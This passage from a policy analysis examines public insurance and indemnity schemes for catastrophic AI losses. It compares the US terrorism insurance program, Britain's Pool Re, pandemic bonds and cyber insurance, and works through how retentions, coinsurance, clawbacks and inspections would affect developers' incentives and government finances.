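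### Did the market recover?

Between about 60 and 80 percent of businesses now buy terrorism cover, depending on the measure. In a survey by the broker Aon, the median price in 2003 was more than 7 percent of a business's property premium. Prices later fell to around 3 percent, and were between 2.5 and 3 percent in more recent Treasury figures. Insurers provide roughly a third of the cover without charging separately for it.

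These figures show that insurance became available and affordable, but they don't show how much of the recovery was due to the federal guarantee. The law also forces insurers to offer the cover, and there was no comparable American market without the program to measure against. Prices might also have fallen because years passed without another attack on the scale of September 11.

The best evidence that insurers still depend on the federal terrorism insurance program comes from January 2015, when Congress let it lapse for 12 days. Insurers had written policies that would exclude terrorism if the program ended, and the lapse triggered those exclusions. But about a quarter of stand-alone terrorism policies in 2024 fell outside the program, so insurers will sell some cover without federal help. Carpenter and colleagues, who want a similar program for AI, point out that many people considered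 terrorism insurance a lost cause in late 2001. They now call the market thriving, but the government carries its largest losses, and Webel sees little success in developing a private replacement.

Insurers have profited from the arrangement. The Treasury estimates that they collected $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 through 2023, or about $3.3 billion a year, without paying significant claims or anything for the federal layer. If a $100 billion attack like the one in the table had a 1 percent chance each year, the Treasury's expected cost after surcharges would be about $400 million a year. A fair premium for that guarantee would be about an eighth of what insurers collected. The government originally chose to charge nothing because of an emergency in the insurance market, which ended long ago.

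### Pools that charge for the guarantee

Britain's terrorism insurance scheme has charged premiums from the beginning. After an Irish Republican Army bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in London in 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and the government and the insurance industry set up a reinsurer called Pool Re the next year. The insurers own it as a mutual and pay premiums into its fund, which has grown to several billion pounds. If an attack emptied the fund, the Treasury would lend Pool Re whatever it needed to pay claims, and Pool Re would repay the loan from later premiums.

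Pool Re pays the Treasury for this promise. Under a 2015 agreement, it paid half of its premium income and a quarter of any surplus. This gives taxpayers something for their risk, but the price depends on Pool Re's earnings, not the Treasury's expected losses. Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims, including those from the IRA bombings of the City of London in 1993 and Manchester in 1996, without needing the Treasury's money.

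A public corporation has run Australia's terrorism reinsurance pool since 2003 and now also runs the cyclone reinsurance mentioned earlier. The pool charges insurers a share of the premium on each commercial property they choose to reinsure, and the share depends on the property's postcode. Rates introduced in 2016 were 16 percent in the centres of the largest cities, 5.3 percent in other urban areas and 2.6 percent elsewhere. The corporation pays the government for a guarantee of up to 10 billion Australian dollars.

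| | United States | Britain (Pool Re) | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge before an attack | None | Premiums | Premiums |
| Basis of the price | No price for the federal layer | For most of its history, location and insured value | Postcode and the insurer's own premium |
| Payment to the state | Surcharges on policies after an attack | A share of premiums and surplus | A yearly payment |
| Reward for precautions | None | A modest discount for some security measures | None in the postcode rates |

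Pricing by location, like Trout's proposed fee based on computing power, partly reflects risk but doesn't reward precautions. A tower in central Sydney is a more likely target than a country warehouse, just as a larger model may be more dangerous than a smaller one, but the tower's owner pays the same premium after hiring guards and strengthening the windows. Pool Re's discount shows that a public pool can reward precautions directly, though a small saving on terrorism cover would rarely cover the cost of an expensive security measure. A discount would matter more to a developer facing a premium of hundreds of millions of dollars.

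Pools like Pool Re collect premiums from their members in good years, so they have money when an attack happens. The American program collects everything afterwards through a surcharge, which would be a problem for AI because it works only if enough undamaged businesses remain to pay. An AI fund would take a very long time to grow large enough to cover a $500 billion loss, but it could pay the first victims while the treasury borrowed the rest.

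### What counts as terrorism?

The American program has never paid a claim because the Treasury has never certified an attack. The Treasury never decided whether to certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which helps explain the House bill's 90-day timetable. Without a decision, an insurer can't know whether federal reinsurance covers its claims, and its customer may not know which part of the policy applies.

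Computer attacks are especially hard to certify as terrorism. In 2021 the Treasury confirmed that losses on eligible cyber policies could count, but Naamane identifies three obstacles. The attack must be violent or dangerous to people, property or infrastructure, and stolen data may not qualify. It must be part of an effort to coerce the American public or government, while many hackers only want money. And the damage must happen in the United States or a few specified places abroad, so an American company whose data was on a foreign server might not get federal support.

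The attack on infrastructure in the running example would easily pass the first test. It would probably pass the second if the attacker wanted political concessions, but might not if the attacker wanted a ransom. A blackout caused by a malfunctioning AI system would fail, because nobody would have been trying to coerce anyone. Since the physical damage could be identical in all three cases, an AI backstop would need to define the event by the model's part in causing the harm, not the attacker's motive. That definition would also lead to disputes, because investigators may struggle to prove how much the model contributed.

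An indemnity has the advantage that no minister would have to certify anything, because it would pay what a court found the developer liable for. But lawsuits can take years, and a law that lets officials certify an AI catastrophe could release money sooner. The official would have to decide whether to spend billions of dollars of public money, probably with little agreement about the facts.

In 2022, GAO recommended that two federal agencies jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks warranted a separate federal insurance program. By the spring of 2025, the agencies still had no date for finishing the assessment. This suggests that a plan to study AI risks first and legislate later could face similar delays.

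The program's largest gap is attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons, which are the most likely means of causing enormous losses. The law doesn't exclude these attacks, but most commercial policies do, and the government reinsures only what insurers owe. A business with terrorism insurance could be attacked with a radioactive bomb and collect nothing from its insurer or the Treasury. GAO reported in 2008 that insurers were generally unwilling to cover such attacks, and Congress has rejected or ignored several bills to treat them separately.

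Public reinsurance for AI would have the same problem. As insurers exclude AI from more of their standard policies, the government would reinsure less and less cover, and an attack with a biological weapon designed by an AI model could fall under two exclusions. This is a better argument for selling indemnities directly to developers than Trout's original one, which was that insurers might not pass the public premium on to developers.

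### Why pandemic insurance failed

Terrorism usually strikes one place, so Webel considers it nearly impossible for an attack to hit every insurer, but Covid-19 closed businesses everywhere in the same weeks. Most policies that covered lost income either required physical damage to the property or excluded viruses, so most businesses collected nothing.

In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, which copied the terrorism program's design but used larger figures. Insurers that chose to join would have offered cover for closures in future pandemics. Once the industry's losses passed $250 million, the government would have paid 95 percent of each insurer's losses above its deductible, up to a total of $750 billion a year. As with terrorism, insurers would have paid no premium for the federal share.

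Large insurance trade groups opposed the bill because they did not want to bear any of the risk. They proposed that businesses buy cover from the government for up to three months of payroll and other expenses, and that insurers only help sell it. The insurer Chubb suggested a compromise in which insurers would carry a small share of small businesses' losses, and a new federal reinsurer would support a separate market for large businesses.

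None of these plans became law. Insurers had a strong argument that they lacked the capital to cover pandemic losses. One trade group estimated in 2020 that closures were costing small businesses alone at least $255 billion a month, and at that rate even the industry's capital at the end of 2024 would last little more than four months. Insurers also need that capital to pay for fires, storms and car accidents. Many business groups wanted insurers to share the risk, so they supported different bills from the insurers.

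Meanwhile, Congress was aiding businesses directly rather than through an insurance scheme. Its main program for small employers lent about $800 billion and later forgave most of the loans. A business that had just received free aid had less reason to pay for cover against the next pandemic, and lawmakers had less reason to argue over an unfamiliar program once the emergency had passed. This is the charity hazard described earlier, and it suggests that the first AI catastrophe might lead to a generous relief bill but no system of premiums for the second.

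### The pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank tried to arrange money for the world's poorest countries before an outbreak. It sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, a type of catastrophe bond, and arranged another $105 million of similar cover through swap contracts. Investors in the riskier class of bonds earned about 11 percentage points a year above a benchmark interest rate, but would lose their entire investment in a bad enough outbreak of a coronavirus or Ebola.

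The bonds paid when an outbreak met measurable conditions, so countries did not have to prove losses. For a coronavirus, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, at least 20 of them in a second country, a rising number of cases in the countries covered, and an outbreak at least 12 weeks old. An independent modeling firm confirmed in April 2020 that Covid-19 had met the conditions, more than a month after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. The bonds and swaps then released about $196 million for 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each.

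A worse flaw was that the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out only if a disease killed enough people in more than one country. In an earlier outbreak, Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but too few in any other country, so the investors kept their money. The bonds matured in July 2020, and the World Bank did not replace them.

A bond for AI catastrophes would need similar measurements, and its designers would have even less experience to draw on. Waiting for harm to spread before paying out reassures investors that they won't lose money over a false alarm, but emergency money can do the most good in the early weeks. A bond triggered by the number of computers an AI system had taken over, for example, would pay nothing if the system did its damage through one power company.

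### Whose carelessness does the guarantee protect?

Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a "straight subsidy" and cite a 2011 study by the economists Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence that it has caused moral hazard. Terrorists don't hold the policies, so any moral hazard must come from the insurers or their customers. The program's rules could plausibly make an insurer careless.

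If one of the ten insurers in the earlier example covered $12 billion of property around a single square and an attack destroyed all of it, the insurer would pay its $2 billion deductible and a fifth of the other $10 billion, for a total of $4 billion. The Treasury would pay the remaining $8 billion and later have to collect $11.2 billion through a surcharge on commercial policyholders nationwide. If the surcharge were uniform, the insurer's own customers would pay only about 3 percent of that. The insurer therefore has much less reason to spread its business across several cities than if it had to pay the whole $12 billion.

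Terrorism insurance can increase the losses from an attack without making one more likely. Building owners also have limited influence over whether an attack happens, because terrorists can choose another target when one becomes harder to hit. A frontier developer decides how well to guard its model, how thoroughly to test it and whether to release it, so it controls much of the probability of a loss as well as its size. An indemnity for developers could therefore do serious harm even if moral hazard in terrorism insurance turned out to be mild.

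GAO raised a similar concern about federal cyber insurance, where policyholders can do more to protect themselves. It warned that without security requirements or incentives, some companies would rely on federal money instead of investing in their defenses. It described a proposal to make federal help depend on meeting cybersecurity requirements. To protect taxpayers, it also suggested charging a fee up front or recovering money from the industry afterwards. Recovering money from the industry would give an individual AI developer little reason to be careful, because a surcharge spread over its competitors and their customers would leave it paying only a fraction of the damage it had caused.

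## Which cost-sharing terms keep deterrence under a public guarantee?

Private insurers rarely rely on price alone to keep customers careful. They also make customers bear part of each loss, refuse some claims, and carry out inspections. A state could write the same terms into an AI indemnity, but most of them work by putting the developer's wealth at risk, and a catastrophe could cost many times what the developer has.

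In the running example, a developer worth $50 billion could cause a $500 billion catastrophe, and spending $1 billion a year on care would cut the yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. Under full cover, the developer takes that care only if its premium falls by at least half of the reduction in expected annual loss.

### Retention and coinsurance

Suppose the developer must bear the first $50 billion of any loss, which is all it is worth. The care then saves its owners 0.4 percent of $50 billion, or $200 million a year, and a lower premium has to provide the other $800 million. An accurate premium for the remaining $450 billion would fall by $1.8 billion, so the actual premium must reflect 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent, of that reduction. This retention lowers the required share by only six percentage points. To justify the care without any premium reduction, the retention would have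 to be $250 billion, five times the developer's worth.

The table repeats the calculation for the other terms discussed below.

| Term | Owners' yearly gain from care, before any premium cut | Share of the treasury's saving that the premium must reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $0 | 50% |
| $10 billion retention | $40 million | 49% |
| $50 billion retention | $200 million | 44% |
| 10 percent coinsurance on the whole loss | $200 million | 44% |
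| $50 billion retention, with shareholders liable for another $50 billion | $400 million | 38% |
| $10 billion retention, with the developer's other $40 billion forfeited for gross negligence | $440 million | 36% |

Retention may lower the required share by three points rather than six. Trout cites an argument by the economists Evans and Gilpatric that owners of a failed company also lose its future profits. If customers and investors left after a catastrophe and the developer lost half its value, its owners would lose $25 billion even under full cover. The premium would then have to reflect 45 percent of the reduction without retention and 42 percent with a $25 billion retention, the most the developer could still pay.

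Retention deters smaller accidents much better than larger ones. A developer with a $50 billion retention pays for all of a $20 billion accident. But as Noema points out, once the damages would bankrupt the developer, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Retention also fails if the harm comes late. If thieves copied a model and used it years after the developer had closed, nobody would be left to pay the retention.

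Coinsurance gives the developer a reason to limit the damage. If it paid 10 percent of every dollar of loss, a $500 billion catastrophe would cost it $50 billion, and halving the damage would save it $25 billion. With a $50 billion retention, the catastrophe would cost it the same amount, but halving the damage would save it nothing. Coinsurance gives the developer less reason to prevent smaller accidents, since a $20 billion accident would cost it only $2 billion, compared with $20 billion under the retention. A $10 billion retention followed by 8 percent coinsurance would keep some of both incentives, and the $500 billion catastrophe would cost the developer about $49 billion.

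### Retrospective premiums

Charging the whole industry after a loss, as is done with nuclear operators, does little to deter the developer that caused the loss, because that developer is already bankrupt, but it does give the other developers a reason to watch it. Suppose five developers agree that if one causes a catastrophe, each of the other four will pay $20 billion. If one developer takes care, it then saves the others a combined $320 million a year in expected payments. If they ran a mutual insurer that passed this saving on to the careful member, the treasury's premium would have to reflect only 32 percent of the remaining reduction in expected losses.

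Peer pressure of this kind has worked in nuclear power. Trout's 2024 paper on liability describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and that members of the operators' mutual must join. When a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored warnings, the institute got them fired by passing the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator.

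AI developers would find this harder, because they compete for the same customers and would have to let rivals' engineers examine their security. The mutual proposed in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) would share insurers' exemption from much of federal antitrust law. That exemption does not cover boycotts, so a mutual could not simply expel a reckless member.

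### Exclusions for gross negligence

An exclusion can deter more than a large retention because careful developers don't bear the excluded loss. Suppose the developer bears the first $10 billion and the state pays victims the rest, but the state takes the developer's remaining $40 billion if a court finds that it was grossly negligent in not taking care. If courts always judged correctly, taking care would cut the owners' expected loss from $500 million a year to $60 million. That gain of $440 million is more than twice the gain under the $50 billion retention. If courts caught only half the careless developers, the gain would be $240 million.

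The order of payment matters because, if gross negligence cancelled the indemnity, the victims of the most reckless developer would collect the least. If the retention had already exhausted the developer's assets, cancelling the indemnity would hurt only the victims.

An exclusion also gives the developer a reason to hide evidence of fault. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that in cyber insurance, lawyers provided by insurers after a breach sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, in case plaintiffs obtain the record. For this reason, Trout prefers liability without fault, as in workers' compensation, but a gross negligence exclusion would reintroduce the question of fault.

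The state could limit the damage by tying the exclusion to a few easily checked duties, such as running an agreed safety test before release, and by punishing concealment separately. Owners of underground fuel tanks faced a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak, according to Yin and colleagues.

### Clawbacks from owners and executives

The state could also hold the company's shareholders liable. Until the 1930s, many American bank shareholders had double liability. If the bank failed, they could owe up to the face value of their shares on top of losing them. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), Felipe Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 similar-sized banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had only limited liability were 29 percent more likely to get into distress. This is good evidence that shareholders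 take more care when they have more to lose.

In the example, an extra $50 billion of shareholder liability would double the owners' gain from care to $400 million. Collecting the money would be difficult because shareholders could sell their shares to people who couldn't pay, and many would be poorer after a catastrophe. If a developer has a rich parent company, a guarantee from the parent would be easier to enforce.

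Executives could never repay much of a $500 billion loss, so taking their pay would be meant to influence their decisions. An executive with $100 million of pay at risk would gain an expected $400,000 a year from the extra care, but a modest bonus for releasing a model early could outweigh that.

Executives have often cashed out much of their pay before a bank fails. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman Brothers took out about $1 billion. Deferring pay makes it easier to recover or cancel. After Wells Fargo's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, its board recovered or cancelled roughly $135 million of pay from two executives, mostly in shares and options they had not yet cashed in.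 The bank paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations.

Putting executives' pay at risk does not always make them careful. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that bank chiefs lost an average of roughly $30 million in the 2008 crisis. Banks whose chiefs had incentives closer to shareholders' did no better than others, and perhaps worse. The chiefs may not have seen the danger, in which case no clawback would have helped. But shareholders of a company that can't pay for its disasters want it to take too much risk. Deferred cash that executives forfeit if the treasury has to pay would therefore work better than deferred shares.

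In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), a theoretical paper, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp conclude that moderate deferral of managers' pay can improve risk management but that very strict requirements backfire. Managers value delayed pay less, so rewarding them for managing risk well becomes more expensive, and the bank does less of it.

### Letting developers choose their terms

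Insurers can learn how risky their customers are from the policies they choose. Suppose the state can't tell a developer with a 0.6 percent yearly risk of causing a loss of at least $50 billion from one with a 1 percent risk. It offers each a choice between full cover and a $50 billion retention with a premium $400 million lower. The retention adds an expected $300 million a year to the safer developer's costs, so that developer takes the discount. It would add $500 million to the riskier developer's, so that one chooses full cover.

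The menu stops working if the state uses it to charge accurate premiums. As with the menu for banks described earlier, the riskier developer would save far more in premiums by posing as the safer one than it would lose through the retention. A developer that could pay any loss would choose honestly only if the low-risk policy left it to bear the whole $500 billion and so gave it no insurance. The developer in the example can't lose more than $50 billion, so even a larger retention would not deter it from lying.

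Even with the small discount, a developer might accept a retention it could not pay, because bankruptcy caps its losses. A developer worth $10 billion with a 1 percent risk would accept the $50 billion retention, because it would save $400 million and its expected loss would be only $100 million. To prevent this, the state would have to demand collateral for the full retention.

The choice also reveals only what the developer believes about its own risk. Trout suspects that the company most willing to race ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger, and that company would accept a large retention. The state could more closely inspect developers that chose full cover. But if inspection cost the riskier developer more than $100 million, that developer would choose the retention to avoid being inspected.

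A discount for accepting inspection may work better than a discount for accepting losses, since its effect doesn't depend on the developer's wealth. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer while monitored. Driving produces much more data than AI catastrophes do, though, and an insurer can tell from a car's sensors whether someone brakes too hard.

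### Inspection and the power to halt training

The state could make the $1 billion of care a condition of cover, but the condition has force only if the law bars uninsured developers from training or releasing frontier models. Otherwise, the developer would be glad to lose its cover. With the $50 billion retention, the careful developer pays an accurate premium of $2.7 billion a year for an indemnity that protects only victims, since its owners lose everything in the catastrophe either way.

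A power to halt training threatens the developer's near-term profits, which matter to it even if it has few assets. If a halt cost the developer $2 billion and inspectors had a 40 percent chance each year of noticing that it had not taken the care, the expected penalty would be $800 million a year. Together with the $50 billion retention, this would just make the care worthwhile, even if the premium never changed.

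The condition has to be enforced, however. Yin and colleagues found that fuel tank owners ignored risk-management rules, even where the rules carried fines. Inspectors of AI developers would also need to know which precautions to demand, and to demand them before a model is released, because halting training doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. But they would only need to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, which is easier than estimating the overall probability of a catastrophe.

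### When does insurance reduce harm?

Trout's 2025 article offers a general test of whether insuring companies makes people safer. Insurance weakens a company's incentive to take care, and the insurer counters this with prices, conditions, inspections and safety research. If these measures outweigh the weaker incentive, insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect. This is possible only where companies were already taking the wrong amount of care, because otherwise the insurer has nothing to correct.

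Trout identifies several problems to correct in frontier AI. Developers cannot pay for catastrophes. They are also racing for market share, and each would rather let its competitors pay for safety research that benefits everyone. Because they share a reputation, one disaster could lead to regulation of them all. Some mainly fear running out of money, and a company that expects to fail commercially unless it moves fast has less reason to protect assets it may lose anyway.

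How much an insurer corrects companies' behaviour depends on the risk and on the insurer. Trout expects the largest effect when a specialised insurer without competitors covers a few large companies that could do rare, severe harm to outsiders. Customers already punish companies for many ordinary product failures, so insurers can add less there. Studies of environmental insurance fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as large leaks, but to have had little effect on routine pollution or even made it worse. Trout predicts the direction of the effect for AI but doesn't try to estimate its size.

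He uses it to compare two laws. The worse one would make many AI companies carry perhaps $100 million of general cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from claims, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives. The better law, the mandate described earlier, would require cover only for named catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more from a financially strong insurer. If developers failed to form a mutual, the government could force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a shared pool for risks that no insurer wants to take alone.

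Two billion dollars is a lot for an insurer but only 0.4 percent of the loss in the example. The $1 billion of care would lower such an insurer's expected payments for that catastrophe by $8 million a year. That saving might pay for a small team of inspectors, but an $8 million discount wouldn't persuade a developer to spend $1 billion. The law would have to rely mainly on the insurer's power to refuse cover, since the developer couldn't operate uninsured.

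### The lesson from cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz, an insurance law professor, and Wolff, a cybersecurity policy scholar, expect much less from insurers. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would identify the best defences and reward companies that used them. They write that most insurers instead set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry. Insurers do ask long lists of questions about security, but a company can truthfully report that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and still have forgotten to enable it on old accounts. An insurer that inspects more thoroughly risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

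Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring a few controls, including multi-factor authentication. He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, insurers paid out only about 32 cents of each premium dollar. But insurers can profit by charging enough overall, so their profit doesn't show that customers suffer fewer attacks, which Schwarcz and Wolff dispute.

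Both sides cite the surge in ransomware claims around 2020, after which many premiums doubled or tripled. Schwarcz and Wolff take it as proof that insurers couldn't predict the risk, while Trout blames the pandemic, which pushed employees onto poorly protected home computers. Either explanation is a problem for an AI insurer, which would face equally unexpected changes.

Trout argues more convincingly that his mandate would remove the competition that made cyber insurers timid, because a developer couldn't threaten to leave the only insurer allowed to cover it. He also argues that even crude premiums based on a company's size discourage it from deploying too much too fast, but they would not reward the $1 billion of care.

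Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules requiring audits, tests and incident reports, though they admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties in choosing safeguards. Trout is closer to them on reporting and also wants developers to disclose more. In Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), Wolff writes that cyber insurers learned to give better advice as data accumulated, and that disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks insurers can manage.

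### Would a state insurer monitor as hard?

Unlike a government official, a private insurer keeps the money it saves by preventing a loss. Trout thinks national compensation funds that charge a flat fee, such as the federal oil spill fund, create the worst moral hazard and make sense only alongside strict regulation. The bankruptcies of public fuel-tank funds in Michigan and Illinois support this view.

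Evidence from Swiss building insurance suggests the opposite. *The Limits of Competition* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1996) compared 19 cantons where a state monopoly insured buildings with seven where private insurers competed. The monopolies charged 70 percent less for very similar cover, spent substantially more on fire prevention and had much lower rates of damage. Several of the competitive cantons are mountainous, which may explain some of the difference in damage.

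After Germany abolished its state insurance monopolies, small customers' premiums rose by about 50 percent within five years and insurers' contributions to fire prevention fell sharply, according to von Ungern-Sternberg (2000). *State Intervention on the Market for Natural Damage Insurance in Europe* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2003) gives public insurers' strong incentive to help prevent damage as a main argument for monopoly. A monopolist that pays for a better fire brigade gets the whole benefit instead of sharing it with rival insurers.

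A state that indemnified every frontier developer would also be a monopolist, and would have far more at stake than any private insurer. With a $10 billion retention, the care in the example would lower the treasury's expected cost by $1.96 billion a year, compared with $8 million for the insurer with a $2 billion limit. A saving of that size would justify a large inspectorate, but the agency could pay for one only if the legislature gave it the budget.

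Swiss public insurers also deal with damage frequently, and when it rises, they tend to spend more on prevention, perhaps because voters demand it. An AI agency could go decades without a catastrophe, and in that time neither voter demands nor its claims records would show whether its inspectors had become less thorough.

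## Could a government afford the losses, and would its promise be believed?

The federal deficit was $2 trillion in fiscal 2026 (Revell 2026, *Federal budget deficit hits $2T as national debt costs surge*), so the $500 billion claim in the running example is about a quarter of what the United States borrows in a year. The Treasury could almost certainly raise the money for one such catastrophe. It is less certain that the Treasury could pay for a much larger one, or that Congress would let it pay everyone it had promised to.

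### How large could the losses be?

No government appears to have published a loss estimate for an AI catastrophe. The closest official figures are for cyberattacks, in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). In the latest data call, insurers estimated that a hypothetical attack on data centers in Virginia would cost them about $14.6 billion. The Treasury would pay $4.8 billion of that and recover all of it through surcharges. The Treasury also modeled a ransomware worm, a program that spreads by itself and locks computers until their owners pay. It estimated a 1 percent chance each year that insured losses would exceed $3.3 billion and a 0.1 percent chance that they would exceed $49.2 billion.

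Insured losses can be a small part of the damage. The WannaCry worm of 2017 did about $4 billion of damage, of which insurers paid about $60 million.

The $240 billion nuclear scenario comes from a 2024 U.S. Treasury report. Attackers disable the safety systems at Indian Point, a closed nuclear plant 36 miles north of Midtown Manhattan. In the model, the plant is still running and the wind is blowing south. Property damage outside the plant is $240.8 billion. If terrorists crash an airliner into the same plant but the safety systems survive, property damage is only $3.9 billion. Loss estimates for an AI scenario could depend as heavily on a single assumption, such as whether a power grid fails for a day or a month.

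Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, erase several trillion dollars of economic output, as insurers rushed to exclude AI and businesses that couldn't get cover stopped using it. The multiple was much smaller for September 11, the report's main historical example, which cost less than three times the value of the lives and property destroyed. The report relies on cyber scenarios for the larger figure.

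Lloyd's, the London insurance marketplace, modeled a scenario of this kind with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In it, an attack on a major payments system costs the world $3.5 trillion of output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2023). The researchers put its probability at about 3.3 percent, or once in 30 years, according to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. That seems high for an event with no close precedent, and the insurers at Lloyd's may benefit from a high estimate because they sell cyber cover. *Lloyd’s human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn* (2024) describes a later scenario, in which the loss ranges from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion depending on the severity of the disease.

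| Scenario | What the figure counts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Virginia data centers and a cloud provider | Insured losses | $14.6 billion |
| Ransomware worm, 1-in-1,000 year | Insured losses | $49.2 billion |
| Sabotage of a nuclear plant near New York | Property outside the plant | $240.8 billion |
| Running example | Damages the developer owes | $500 billion |
| Attack on a payments system | American output over five years | $1.1 trillion |
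| Pandemic | World output over five years | $13.6 trillion |

The treasury would not owe all the lost output shown in the last two rows, because courts usually reject claims for purely financial losses. A factory that closes because of a distant blackout may have no claim, although the government would still lose the taxes the factory would have paid.

Congress provided roughly $120 billion after Hurricane Katrina and the other storms of 2005, and about $4.6 trillion in response to Covid-19. The running example would cost about four times as much as the hurricane relief and a ninth as much as the Covid response. But Trout and colleagues put Covid's direct health losses in the United States at more than $10 trillion. If a court held a developer liable for a pandemic that severe, the treasury could owe twice what Congress spent on Covid-19.

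### Reserves or borrowing

Suppose the indemnity covers the whole $500 billion and the yearly probability is 1 percent. The fair premium is $5 billion a year, so after ten years the government has collected $50 billion. The chance that the catastrophe happens within those ten years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Without interest, the fund would need 100 years to reach $500 billion, and the chance that the catastrophe would come first would be 63 percent. If the fund earned 3 percent a year above inflation, it would need 47 years, and the chance would fall to 38 percent.

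A private insurer would have to fill the gap with investors' capital. Collier and colleagues put the capital of the world's reinsurers at between $700 billion and $800 billion, and that capital already backs policies against hurricanes, earthquakes and other risks. Capital also becomes more expensive after a disaster. One study they cite estimated that, between 1970 and 1994, a $10 billion catastrophe raised average reinsurance prices by 19 to 40 percent.

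A government can wait until a catastrophe happens and then borrow to cover the losses. At an interest rate of 4.5 percent, a $500 billion debt would cost $22.5 billion a year in interest, or about $66 per American. This ability to borrow, more than any fund it could build, makes a government a better insurer of catastrophes than a company.

A federal reserve fund would also add less to the government's ability to pay than its balance suggests. Such funds normally hold Treasury bonds, which are debts that one part of the government owes another. To turn the bonds into cash for victims, the Treasury would have to borrow from the public or raise taxes. Collecting the premiums would still have helped, because the government would have borrowed $50 billion less in the meantime. But it would have gained as much by using them to reduce the deficit without creating a fund.

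A fund lets an agency pay the first claims without waiting for Congress. Collier and colleagues propose a property reinsurer that would pay smaller losses from its reserves, while the Treasury would pay for larger ones under a contract. For the most extreme losses, the reinsurer could borrow from the Treasury on terms agreed in advance.

If the government spent all its premiums on safety research, it would have to borrow $500 billion to cover a catastrophe after ten years instead of $450 billion, or 11 percent more. But the research might prevent the catastrophe. One year's $5 billion would pay for itself if it cut the yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.9 percent for ten years, because that would lower the expected loss by $500 million a year. Nobody knows whether research would achieve that, but Trout's plan to spend some of the fees this way would do little harm to a government that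 can borrow easily. A government that can't would need to hold reserves in foreign assets that keep their value when its own economy collapses.

### How the budget would record the promise

The federal budget records most insurance programs on a cash basis, counting premiums as income when they arrive and claims as spending when the government pays them. An AI indemnity that charged the fair premium of $5 billion a year would therefore appear to earn that amount annually until a catastrophe. If it charged half the fair premium, it would still appear to earn $2.5 billion a year.

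A 1990 law requires the budget to record the expected lifetime cost of loans and loan guarantees when the government commits to them, but Congress left insurance on a cash basis. If Congress applied the 1990 method to the indemnity, the budget would subtract the expected claims of $5 billion from each year's premium. The budget would then record no gain or loss if the government charged a fair premium, and a yearly cost of $2.5 billion if it charged half that.

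Fair-value accounting also includes what private investors would charge for bearing the risk. The table assumes that they would charge twice the expected loss.

| Accounting method | Result with a $5 billion premium | Result with a $2.5 billion premium |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, in a year without a claim | $5 billion gain | $2.5 billion gain |
| Expected cost | 0 | $2.5 billion cost |
| Fair value | $5 billion cost | $7.5 billion cost |

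Critics of fair-value accounting object that it records a cost the government never pays in cash. Its defenders answer that taxpayers bear the same risk investors would, and dislike it for the same reasons. Collier and colleagues would have a federal reinsurer charge only a modest amount above the expected loss, which puts them closer to the critics. A modest markup is reasonable for hurricanes, which barely affect national income. An AI catastrophe would be more likely to come with a recession, when taxpayers could least afford a large bill, so the case for fair value is stronger for AI.

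Both alternatives to cash accounting require an estimate of the probability of a loss. If credible estimates differed a hundredfold, a government that wanted the program to look cheap could choose the lowest.

Lawmakers might see some of the cost before voting. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the effect of most bills over ten years, and for terrorism insurance it has included expected claims even though no attack has triggered the program. But it doesn't count money that a future Congress might decide to spend. In the nuclear sabotage scenario, the industry's layers would cover $16.1 billion. The budget includes nothing for the other $225 billion or so because Congress would still have to approve that spending. A written AI indemnity would therefore look more expensive than an unwritten guarantee, even if both cost taxpayers the same.

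### When the catastrophe also weakens the government

The federal government collects about 17 percent of the country's output in taxes. If a catastrophe erased $3 trillion of output over five years, the government would lose about $500 billion in revenue, as much as the claim. A crash in AI shares could add to the loss. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could trigger a sell-off, and report that AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns between ChatGPT's launch and their report.

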